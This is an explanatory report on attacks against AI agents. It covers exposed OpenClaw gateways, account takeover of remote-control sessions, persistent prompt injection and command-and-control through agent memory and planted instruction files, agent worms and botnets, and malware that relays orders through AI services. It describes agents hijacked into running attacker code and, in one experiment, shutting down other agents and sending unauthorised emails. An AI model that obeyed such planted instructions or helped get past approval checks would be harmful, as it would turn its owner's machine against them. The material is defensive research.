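SecurityScorecard searched for recognisable features of the software, such as the title of its control page and the small icon that browsers display beside it. This method can find gateways on any port. The first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances. About a day later, when the company finished writing, a search by icon had found 40,214. SecurityScorecard presents the rise as growth it watched in real time, but the change of method may explain part of it.

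The unit being counted also changed. The 40,214 instances were at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so some addresses had more than one. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* places those addresses in 76 countries. The later figure of 42,900 counts addresses, using a live feed that SecurityScorecard refreshed every 15 minutes. It isn't directly comparable with Bitsight's 30,000, which is a running total of instances.

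Actual exposure also grew. Bitsight's daily count rose 177% between 27 and 28 January. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, company representative Turner notes that a first scan for a vulnerability usually finds most of the exposure, which then declines. With OpenClaw, the number kept climbing as more people adopted it.

In all these counts, "exposed" means that a stranger on the internet could reach and recognise the gateway or its control page, not necessarily that they could get in. The newest version at the time of Bitsight's study required a password or token from outside visitors, although Cruz found that it accepted a single letter. Earlier versions could run with no authentication, and people were still installing some of them. Cruz did not try to enter anyone else's gateway, so the Bitsight count cannot show how many were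 unprotected.

SecurityScorecard describes its 42,900 addresses as hosting control panels "with full system access", but an icon or page title shows only that a panel exists, not whether it needs a password. Some of the company's other figures are also hard to accept. It links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier security breaches, more than the total number of instances it reports, while the first press coverage put that number at 549. It also states that none of the instances were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but Cruz quotes a team that was running one on OpenClaw's default port. Probes reached that decoy within minutes, and the more skilled attackers ignored the language model and tried to break into the gateway directly.

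The companies also disagree about the cause. SecurityScorecard blames the default settings, saying a new installation listens on every network connection. OpenClaw's current documentation describes that behaviour only for container images, and in the setup menu Cruz saw in early 2026, the owner chose the setting, with local-only access among the options. Containers may account for some of the exposed gateways, but many owners probably opened theirs on purpose.

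Most of these gateways appear to have been on rented servers, since both companies found them concentrated among cloud and hosting providers. The counts are much less informative about laptops, because an internet scan cannot detect a gateway that listens only locally, however vulnerable it is.

### The one-click flaw

CVE-2026-25253, a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also affected those hidden gateways. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with finding it.

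The fault was in the browser control panel, which stores the owner's access token for the gateway. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a link could set which gateway the panel used. The panel then connected and sent the token without checking the address or asking the owner to confirm. An attacker could therefore create a link that made the panel send the token to the attacker's server.

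The attacker still had to reach a gateway that accepted only local connections, and did so through the victim's browser. The browser ran on the same machine as the gateway, so a malicious page open in it could connect. The restriction blocked outside computers as designed, but it could not distinguish the owner's control panel from a malicious page in the same browser.

MITRE catalogues the attack as AML.CS0050 and reports that it took milliseconds after the click. With the token, an attacker could turn off user confirmation and run the agent's commands directly on the computer instead of in the sandbox. Both safeguards were settings on the gateway, so the token that gave access to the gateway was enough to remove them, and no step of the attack required deceiving the model.

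OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released at the end of January. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability record, lists every earlier version as affected. It includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which found that a working demonstration of the attack existed. CISA judged that a successful attack would give total control of the software, but that attackers could not automate the whole attack. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation.

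Owners were slow to update. SecurityScorecard identified the version names on 23,505 control panels soon after the release, and only 22% had the name OpenClaw. The rest still had the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, which the company associates with versions from before the fix. It told owners to replace all their tokens after updating. The new version stops the panel from leaking a token, but an attacker may already have a copy of the old one.

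### Later flaws and present exposure

Two similar mistakes about trust soon became public. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026), published on 4 February, describes a flaw that let any program on the same machine change the gateway's settings without signing in and use them to run commands. Another flaw could make the gateway's computer try to connect to addresses chosen by someone else. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the fix to version 2026.2.14.

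By 30 April, OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports in under four months. It published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical. The confirmed problems included faulty authentication, ways to escape the sandbox, and connections that gained a wider scope when they reconnected.

The OpenClaw project judges security reports against its own trust model, which excludes many things an owner might worry about. For example, it usually rejects a report that prompt injection made the agent do something harmful, unless the attack also got past a policy, a sign-in check or the sandbox. The number of published advisories therefore measures departures from OpenClaw's design and is a poor guide to how much harm an agent working as designed could do.

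The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Two were high severity and none was critical. One lesson for long-running agents was that if an owner withdraws someone's access, the gateway must apply the change to tasks already under way. The actionable findings were fixed in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term support release, 2026.7.33.

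Software built around OpenClaw can have the same flaws. In August researchers reported that a malicious web page could tamper with a local model server left exposed by NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for deploying OpenClaw agents. An attacker could change how the server prepared the model's input, adding lasting instructions hidden from both the owner and the agent. Nvidia's fix covered macOS and Linux but not yet Windows, according to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026).

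The exposure counts date from January and February 2026, so they don't measure how many gateways strangers can reach today. Pogorelec reports that, since version 2.0, OpenClaw's setup stops a network installation that would expose the agent without authentication. Owners can still weaken a gateway's security afterwards. The current documentation describes a mode with no shared password or token, which OpenClaw intends for private networks and warns owners not to use on public ones.

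## Who can give the agent orders, and what could they make it do?

An agent program cannot independently verify who wrote a message. It acts on whatever the relay or gateway accepts, so anyone who passes the check there can command it. Five parties can direct an agent, or set the rules for those who do, without compromising any part of the system.

| Party | What establishes their identity | What they can direct | What limits them | Who might notice misuse |
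|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | A sign-in and, for Codex, a paired phone | Anything the agent can reach on the machine | Permission settings and any sandbox | Anyone at the machine, or the employer |
| Someone using the holder's account or paired device | The same sign-in or phone | The same things | The same limits, plus device checks or a phone lock if the holder uses them | The holder |
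| Workplace administrator | An administrator's account, or control of the machine's management software | Which features, tools and approval rules apply | The controls the product offers | Employees whose settings change |
| Provider | The agent program's encrypted connection to the provider's servers | Messages that cross the relay, and the model's replies | Rules on the laptop, contracts and the law | Possibly nobody outside the company |
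| People in a connected chat | A chat account that the owner has admitted | Any tools the owner gave that agent | The list of admitted accounts, and tool restrictions | Other people in the chat |

### What a remote session inherits

A remote session starts with everything the owner has already set up. According to OpenAI, a remote Codex session has the computer's files, credentials and permissions, along with its earlier conversations, plugins, browser setup and local tools. Claude Code works similarly. If the owner has connected the agent to a mailbox and left a browser signed in to an online shop, the agent may be able to use both without the remote user needing either password.

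The person holding the phone does not need to know what is on the computer. For TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone*, a journalist asked Codex whether a computer's Downloads folder contained any files of concern. Codex found an image of a driving licence and some bank statements, and renamed the sensitive files after the journalist accepted a permission prompt.

The session also inherits the machine's restrictions, so any sandbox and approval rules still apply. But Anthropic notes that Remote Control adds no sandbox of its own. Some tools also work outside a sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general desktop work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. But according to the security firm Pluto Security, Cowork's computer use feature can take screenshots, move the mouse and type on the real computer.

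### People who can pass for the account holder

Anthropic's relay checks only the account by default, so anyone with access to the owner's account can give the agent the same orders as the owner. That could be a relative who knows the phone's passcode, a colleague at an unlocked computer, or a distant thief with a copied login. With Codex, the thief would also need a paired device.

The owner has the best chance of noticing someone else's orders, because remote messages appear in the terminal as they arrive and approval requests can trigger a phone notification. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a page that can list the device, approximate location and date of each sign-in. Someone using the owner's phone would not add an unfamiliar entry to that list.

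The page is also unavailable to people who sign in through an employer's single sign-on system, so they depend more on the employer. OpenAI includes Codex use on local machines in the compliance records it offers organisations, according to its *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. People with personal accounts usually have no security team reading such records.

### Employers and connected chats

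Workplace administrators mostly set rules for the agent rather than give it tasks. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, they can fix the approval policy and sandbox mode, and restrict which MCP servers employees may use. They also control managed hooks, which are programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Hooks are the closest administrators come to giving orders, because they choose code that runs on the employee's machine. Employees cannot override these rules in their own settings, and neither can someone who steals an employee's login.

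Enabling remote access does not let an administrator steer the session. Anthropic says that even if an organisation makes Claude Code connect automatically, the session appears only in the employee's own Claude apps and nobody else gets access.

Anthropic's organisation-wide switch governs the organisation's accounts but may not cover an employee who signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop. Employers can use a separate setting on the laptop to turn Remote Control off for every account used there.

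In a connected chat, the agent program relies on the chat service to identify the sender, so anyone who takes over an authorized account can use the agent's tools. In a group chat, every member can also read the agent's replies, and if the agent asks for approval there, the program must check which member answered. But other members may also notice a strange request and question it.

### A stolen login in three situations

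Suppose a thief copies the login that keeps a developer's browser signed in to Claude. The developer hasn't turned on Trusted Devices, Anthropic's optional check on each browser and phone, which is off by default.

If Remote Control is off, the thief cannot use it to reach the laptop, because it can only be started from the laptop itself. The thief can still use up the developer's paid usage, read past chats and perhaps use other services connected to the account. The thief may also be able to read stored transcripts of past Remote Control sessions, including any file contents in them.

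If Remote Control is on and the session is in manual mode, the thief can find the session in the developer's list and type into it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude can read files in manual mode without approval, so the thief can ask about the project and see the answers without triggering an approval prompt. Edits and most commands do trigger a prompt, but it appears in the thief's browser, where the thief can approve it. The agent can then do much of what the developer could do at the command line, such as changing code or using saved keys.

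A sandbox makes more difference because it can restrict a command even after someone approves it. An approved command cannot read the developer's keys if the sandbox blocks the folder that holds them, or send files to outside network addresses if the sandbox blocks those. The thief can still see whatever the agent reads, because the relay delivers the conversation to the thief's browser. Claude Code can also ask for approval to retry a command outside the sandbox, so the sandbox protects less if a remote user can approve exceptions than if an administrator has fixed its limits.

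### Why remote approval does not stop a thief

Approval prompts guard against an agent that misunderstands its task or follows text an attacker has planted. They don't help if the attacker is the one approving the actions. In a personal blog post, Hsu points out that Remote Control users approve actions from the same phone that sends the orders, so an attacker who takes over that channel can both send orders and approve the resulting actions.

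*ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman, describes a laboratory demonstration using Dispatch, in which control of a signed-in Claude web session was enough to make Claude's desktop agent run a program and to give the necessary approvals. Weizman reports that Anthropic acknowledged the finding as valid and aimed to retire Dispatch at the end of October 2026. Weizman argues that Remote Control has the same weakness because it accepts a signed-in web session as proof that the user wants something done on the computer. The published demonstration doesn't cover Remote Control, but the argument fits Anthropic's description of that feature's default settings.

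Automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, has a similar limit. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised, and a specific enough message can clear some blocks. A thief's messages count as the user's, so they can clear those blocks too. Other blocks remain regardless of the messages, so the classifier may still stop part of what a thief attempts.

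Remote users cannot switch a Claude Code session into auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks, but a session the developer started in either mode stays in it when someone connects remotely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode around June 2026. An attacker who reached one of those sessions would see very few permission prompts.

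A developer at the laptop might see the thief's prompt first and refuse it, but Anthropic's figures give little reason to rely on this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

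The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own machines. Anthropic published the results to support its switch to auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The study did not test whether auto mode's classifier would stop someone who had stolen the user's account.

### What attackers have done

Attackers have already stolen logins of the kind this example assumes, using infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect saved passwords and login cookies. A stolen cookie gets past two-factor authentication because the website treats its holder as already signed in. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic began signing affected users out in August. Anthropic also removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It told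 users to remove the malware first, because signing out stops the stolen sessions but leaves the infection in place.

Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant, saw Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% of the account's limit even after stopping the Claude services running there. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic told De Swardt that someone had used a compromised session key to create access tokens for Claude Code. The rise in usage was the first warning, but a usage meter would be poor at detecting an intruder who sent an agent only one or two orders.

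Both reports describe the theft of paid usage, but neither describes an attacker steering an agent on a victim's computer. The tokens may not have allowed that, because Remote Control does not accept Anthropic's long-lived tokens. The stolen browser sessions matter more because they could pass Remote Control's default check, and the architecture would then permit an attacker to take over a running remote session.

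Such a takeover would gain the thief little on a computer already running their malware. It would matter more if the victim had a second machine signed in to the same account. In Weizman's example, an employee uses a personal Claude account on a work laptop, so a compromised browser at home could expose the employer's source code.

Attackers can also avoid the official relay. OSV's *MAL-2026-13376* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a malicious package that opened the computer it was installed on to remote control through that computer's Claude program. Anthropic's account and device checks do not protect this route, because the orders do not pass through its relay. The package's existence does not show that anyone used it against a victim.

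### What the relay protects, and what it leaves to trust

Because the work runs locally, the user does not have to copy a whole project to a cloud machine. Cloud relays keep laptops out of internet scans, and short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone copies one. These measures help against outsiders who attack the connection, but they do little against someone who controls the account, because that person can sign in normally without stealing a connection credential.

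They also leave the provider with a great deal of power. A company that can read the relay's traffic can also delay or withhold messages. In principle, it could insert a message that the laptop would treat as the owner's. End-to-end encryption would remove some of that power, but a company that also runs the model would still supply the replies that determine which commands the agent program runs.

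Anthropic has also moved some of the safety review to its own servers. It says that in sessions using this service, the server's verdict determines whether each action it reviews can go ahead. One company can therefore relay the order, run the model that chooses the action and decide whether the action is safe.

Rules on the laptop give customers some independence from the provider. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every permission mode, and a sandbox restricts a command no matter who ordered it. But Anthropic also writes the program that enforces the deny rules, so customers must still rely on its internal controls, its contracts and the law. They might not detect an order inserted at the relay, because on the laptop it could look like any other message from the phone. The design gives the provider this power, but that is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has used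 it. An intruder who gained control of the provider's systems could have the same power over every connected machine.

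## How can text the agent reads become a command channel?

An attacker without access to the owner's account or gateway can still put text where the agent will read it. Suppose the agent opens a web page during the README task and obeys a prompt injection there. The attacker had to choose the resulting action in advance and cannot follow it with another, and the injected text leaves the model's context when the session ends. *Zombie Agents* (2026) calls ordinary prompt injection "one-shot" for this reason, in contrast to attacks that write instructions into an agent's long-term memory, where the agent reads them in later sessions.

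Injected text is already on the open web, but it is rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the injections follow a few recurring templates. The paper describes the result as interference between websites and the AI systems that use them, which is far less than remote control.

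### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, set out how an injection can grow into something closer to malware. They call it promptware, meaning malicious instructions that do the work of malware by way of a language model. A kill chain is a security term for the stages of an attack, each of which gives defenders a chance to interrupt it. This one has seven:

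1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's context through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do things it was trained or told to refuse, which is known as jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected instructions make the model look for files, tools and accounts within reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond a single exchange with the model.
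5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised agent.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or running code.

An attack can skip or combine stages. For example, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the agent would carry out the same request for its owner, and an attack can reach its objective without command and control. Reconnaissance comes later than in a conventional break-in, where the attacker studies the target first, because injected instructions can have the model examine its surroundings.

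Brodt and colleagues set two conditions for command and control. The attacker's instructions must persist, and the application must fetch untrusted content from the internet. If the instructions persist but the application fetches nothing, the agent keeps repeating the original orders, while an application that only fetches content has to be injected afresh each time. When both conditions hold, the stored instruction sends the agent back to a source that the attacker can edit to issue new orders. The agent then polls for work, much as Claude Code does when Remote Control is on. These conditions cover only the delivery of orders, and the attacker still needs a return path for the results.

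Some stored instructions, such as those in a poisoned email left in a mailbox, reach the model again only if a later request leads the agent to retrieve them. Instructions in an assistant's long-term memory are more dependable, because the application adds that memory to every conversation. Instruction files on a user's own machine can serve the same purpose. *Bad Memory* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all use plain-text files to carry the user's guidance from one session to the next.

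These stores often keep no record of who wrote what. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation found that the agent saved website text, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date.

A legitimate service can meet both conditions by design. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which an OpenClaw agent joins when its owner installs a skill. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the skill instructed the agent to add a recurring task. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetched a list of steps from Moltbook's server and followed it. The steps were innocuous, such as checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment. But the owner had in effect agreed to all later versions of the list, and anyone able to edit it could have proposed new actions to every agent that had joined.

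*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an experiment in which someone other than the agent's owner got it to save a link to a document of rules that they could keep editing. Following rules this person added, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents.

### Control through the model or through an implant

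Sometimes an injection only installs ordinary malware on the machine. The agent runs one command that installs an implant, which then contacts the attacker by itself. Brodt and colleagues do not count this as command and control through promptware, because the model plays no part in later orders. Their examples of this kind of attack include a demonstration against Claude's computer use feature in October 2024 and another against Devin, an AI software-engineering agent, in 2025.

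An implant carries out its orders as written and can keep working after the owner removes the agent, but it is an unfamiliar program that security software can find. An attacker who commands the agent through its model has less certain control, because the model may refuse or misunderstand an order, the agent must be running, and any limits on its tools still apply. But this attacker needs no extra program on the machine and can leave the details of a task to the model.

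Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and only two showed command and control through the model. In October 2024 the security researcher Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page. In January 2026 Varonis Threat Labs disclosed Reprompt, an attack in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from an attacker's server after the user clicked a link.

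Both were researchers' demonstrations against chat assistants. They stole data but did not run commands on the user's computer. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as a foothold that lasts across sessions, yet they list Reprompt's foothold as lasting for one session, so on a strict reading only the ChatGPT case meets both conditions.

The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks reached four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while the table of totals adds up to 22. The case-by-case table supports 22, with none in 2023, seven in 2024 and fifteen from 2025 onwards. The introduction's figure of 15 matches only the count from 2025 onwards. No attack reached more than five of the seven stages.

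Attacks in the survey grew more elaborate over time. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 since. Coding assistants, which can run commands and often have access to credentials, were the target in seven of those 21 and in none of the earlier cases. But Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend reflects what researchers have managed to show more than how often criminals attack.

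### Two OpenClaw demonstrations

The survey ends just before a demonstration in which the security company HiddenLayer gained the same kind of control over OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. MITRE dates the demonstration to 3 February 2026 and catalogues it as AML.CS0051. OpenClaw read a malicious web page that imitated its internal control markers and tricked the model into running a script. The script planted instructions in the prompts of future sessions, which let the attacker issue new commands from a remote server.

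HiddenLayer's attack used ordinary code once, to plant the instructions, and after that the agent itself acted as an implant. The case shows that such control is possible, but MITRE's summary gives no success rate to indicate how reliable it is.

The other case, AML.CS0049, is dated 26 January. Researchers put a poisoned OpenClaw skill on ClawdHub, a registry for sharing skills. A malicious prompt hidden in the skill could lead the agent to run any code on the user's system. This too was a proof of concept, and MITRE describes no continuing channel to the attacker. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but it links that figure to API flaws that gave people a false sense of trust in the skill, and the figure should not be read as a count of compromised machines.

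Real attackers have used skills to make their instructions persist. *Bad Memory* cites a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign in which malicious skills altered the files that hold OpenClaw's personality and memory. Deleting such a skill doesn't undo the change, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell an entry the user wrote from one a skill inserted. The campaign met the first condition for command and control, but *Bad Memory* does not show attackers sending new orders afterwards.

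Developers can close particular routes. After Cisco demonstrated a lasting compromise of Claude Code's memory, Anthropic blocked the method in version 2.1.50. Cisco targeted memory that the program manages itself. Files that users keep for their agents are harder to protect, because the agent is supposed to read them and may also be expected to update them.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

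On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package on a customer's computer (*Markdown Is the New Executable*). The agent was following a planted instruction file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

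This was a real attack, but it was blocked before the malicious code ran. Forever Security later reproduced it on Codex and Claude Code, using the original file and package in an isolated virtual machine for the Codex test. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of the company's attempts.

Forever Security's explanation is that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and an agent started there treats the file as guidance from its owner. The company showed that this route works, but not that the attacker used it. About half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes, so its customers may not be typical. KIberblick adds that since September,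 Claude Code has read Codex's type of instruction file in folders that lack Claude Code's own type, so one planted file can now reach both agents.

The file would have met the first condition for command and control, because the agent would read it again whenever it started in that folder. But it was meant to install a conventional malicious package, and Forever Security does not describe the agent checking back for further instructions. The company says such a file could also make the agent send the attacker its login token, which would give the attacker another way in, through the owner's account.

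How much risk these files add is disputed. In an earlier demonstration, summarised by daily.dev, a compromised software library wrote an instruction file for Codex. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library. That conclusion is reasonable when the attacker's code is already running on the machine, since the code could do the damage without the agent. It is less convincing for the Downloads folder, where the attacker only needs to deliver a text file. Forever Security itself says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are working as designed.

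A planted file does not always work, either. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave Claude Code and another agent, OpenCode, 36 programming tasks with and without malicious files meant to make them write insecure code. The share of secure answers changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. This does not contradict Forever Security's result, which came from asking an agent to install a package, not to write subtly worse code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer, while OpenCode almost never did, although the file came up in its reasoning.

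Attackers can also plant files that work without prompt injection. Google Cloud describes a real attack that used a malicious project configuration file, linked to a known threat actor, which security engines failed to detect for several days. When someone opens the project, a code editor processes the file, and as a result the attacker's code is downloaded and run.

### Researchers' code on real companies' machines

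In two tests in 2026, researchers got agents outside their control to run harmless code, which places the tests between a laboratory demonstration and an attack. In the first, researchers at the security company Tenet submitted fake error reports containing instructions for coding agents. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test package. By 17 June, Tenet had identified 2,388 exposed organisations.

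The second test concerned files that websites publish to guide AI systems. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up found 8,265 of these files on the sites of defence contractors and large companies. In 120 of them, the text pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and supplied packages that would contact their server. The first contact came within an hour. The websites' owners had no hostile intent, but their out-of-date text could have directed agents to an attacker's code.

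Both tests give stronger evidence than a laboratory trial would that deployed agents will act on text from outsiders. They show a way to deliver conventional code, and once it is delivered, an attacker would no longer need the model.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next. An agent worm spreads as text that each agent reads, stores and passes on. (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind, in which an AI agent breaks into other computers.) A worm could give an attacker many agents to command, but its spread does not by itself create a channel for sending them new orders.

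*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both spread and remote control on copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. The 2,250 trials covered five language models, three delivery routes and three kinds of malicious task. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions persisted, ran after a restart and spread to another agent, which happened in 63% of trials. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

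One of the three tasks was to fetch further orders from a web address, which is command and control as Brodt and colleagues use the term. This task succeeded in 57% of its trials, but the rate varied widely between models. Averaging the published results for each model gives 26% for Kimi-K2.5 and 94% for Minimax-M2.5.

The success rate also depended on the delivery route. Malicious skills succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the planted instructions were still there after five restarts, and no agent removed them unprompted.

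Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that spread through skills and web pages, which carried the text unchanged, averaged more than four steps. Those that spread through direct messages averaged three, because each agent reworded the instructions and they became vaguer.

Blocking the agents' shell commands stopped the malicious tasks but barely affected persistence or spread. This left what the researchers call asymptomatic carriers, agents that do no visible harm but still pass the instructions on. A sandbox that kept changes away from the agent's real files reduced all three to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could analyse had turned it on.

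The paper is unclear about whether blocking shell commands would cut the attacker's channel. It first says that fetching new orders does not depend on the shell, but later says the block worked because fetching them used a shell command. An agent that fetched its orders with a separate web tool might therefore get around the block.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real spread would probably be slower. Their agents used default settings, and the channels between them carried no other messages to compete for a model's attention. People might also notice an odd request and step in. The paper's projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents depends heavily on how many agents each infected agent meets in one cycle of interaction. The researchers assumed five and multiplied that by the 84% success rate they had measured, so in the projection each infected agent infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others at first.

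Other studies support the basic result but show that much depends on the setting. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), one message started chains of three infections in each of three agent frameworks. The agents' scheduled activity kept the chains going, with no human action after the message arrived. These trials also took place in isolated test systems.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 318 infected agents in 12 laboratory runs. Of these, 53% never infected another agent, and the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the traced infections. Agents infected early passed the instructions to an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others. That average later fell below one as fewer uninfected agents remained.

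Spreading an infection through social media looks much harder. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tried to infect agents through posts on a private imitation of Moltbook and found infection "extremely difficult to obtain". The agents had many other posts to read and were more sceptical of social media text. Several worm experiments pass malicious text directly to an agent, so they may overstate what one post among hundreds could achieve.

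### Agents as recruits for a botnet

A botnet is a group of compromised machines that one attacker controls. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could use agents to build one without contacting any victim directly. When a user asks for a software project or skill by name, the model sometimes supplies the wrong full name. If an attacker has registered that name, they control what the agent downloads.

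The researchers tested the whole sequence with their own code. Coding assistants fetched the planted material and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the product. The range was 40% to 100% for OpenClaw and two related assistants. OpenClaw with one OpenAI model misused its own tools in all ten trials but ran the researchers' code in only four.

These numbers come from small samples, with 20 trials for each coding set-up and ten for each set-up of the other assistants. All the full tests on coding assistants used the same software project. Some of the assistants acted on the planted text only after the user asked a follow-up question.

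The underlying error, naming the wrong owner, is much more common for newer projects. Without web search, six models made it in 92.4% of requests for projects from 2025, but in only 0.9% for projects from 2018 or earlier. Searching the web largely prevented it. In one set of tests, a coding assistant that searched first was right 93.4% of the time, and one that did not was right 0.9% of the time.

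Spira and colleagues envisage an attack in which an agent would install a conventional bot that receives commands directly from the attacker. The attacker would use agents to gain access to machines, but would not control those machines through the agents' models. Spira and colleagues did not build such a botnet.

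## How does malware use AI services to receive its orders?

The conventional bot in Spira and colleagues' scenario would take its commands directly from the attacker. Malware can also receive commands through an AI service, even if the victim's machine has no agent to hijack.

Security companies use labels such as "AI-driven" and "AI-enabled" for malware that uses AI services in different ways. An AI service can relay the attacker's orders to the malware, choose what the malware does next, or help the person running the attack.

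| Role of the AI service | What it does | Who chooses the next action | What the infected machine contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Stores or passes on orders and results | The attacker | The AI service |
| Decision-maker | Picks an action using information about the machine | A model, within limits the attacker set | The AI service, or an attacker's server with a model behind it |
| Assistant | Writes code, runs servers or sorts stolen data for the attacker | The attacker, often on the model's advice | Usually an ordinary server run by the attacker |

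### SesameOp: an AI service as a mailbox

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion that had lasted several months. The attackers had set up malicious processes that passed commands to web shells, small programs planted on a web server to run the commands they receive. While searching for other tampered software, the investigators found a backdoor that could connect this internal setup to systems outside the network. They named it SesameOp and published their analysis in November 2025. They judged that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage.

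SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants on OpenAI's models. A developer's account stored a short description of each assistant, along with messages. The attackers used that storage as a mailbox, and the exchange went roughly like this:

1. The implant connected to OpenAI with a key to an account and looked for an entry meant for it.
2. A label on the entry told the implant either to wait or to collect an order.
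3. If there was an order, the implant fetched it, decrypted it and ran it on the victim's machine.
4. The implant posted the encrypted result as a new message and added an entry to show the attackers that it was ready.

The attackers and the implant could therefore communicate without ever connecting to each other.

Part of the SesameOp malware had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but the malware never ran a model. Text stored in an assistant does nothing until a program requests a model's response to it. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models. Safety training, which leads models to refuse harmful requests, was therefore irrelevant. The stored messages were also encrypted, so anyone reading them would have found only scrambled text.

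Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. This stopped the attackers from sending orders through that account, but it could not remove the web shells and malicious processes from the victim's network. The attackers had used the API's normal functions, so OpenAI had no flaw to patch. At the time, Microsoft expected OpenAI to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. Retiring it would end this method, but attackers could use other services that store customers' text in the same way.

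### Grok and Copilot as go-betweens

SesameOp depended on a key and an account, which OpenAI could disable. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) tests whether malware could use an AI service without either. The researchers needed an AI assistant that anyone could use without signing in and that would fetch any web page on request. xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot met both conditions, with minor restrictions.

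The researchers built a website disguised as a Siamese cat fan club and wrote a Windows program to act as the implant. The program gathered basic information about the computer, opened the assistant's public web page in an embedded browser and asked the assistant to summarise a page on the cat site. The request carried the computer's details to the site. The site returned a page containing a command, the assistant repeated the command in its answer, and the program ran it. In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator.

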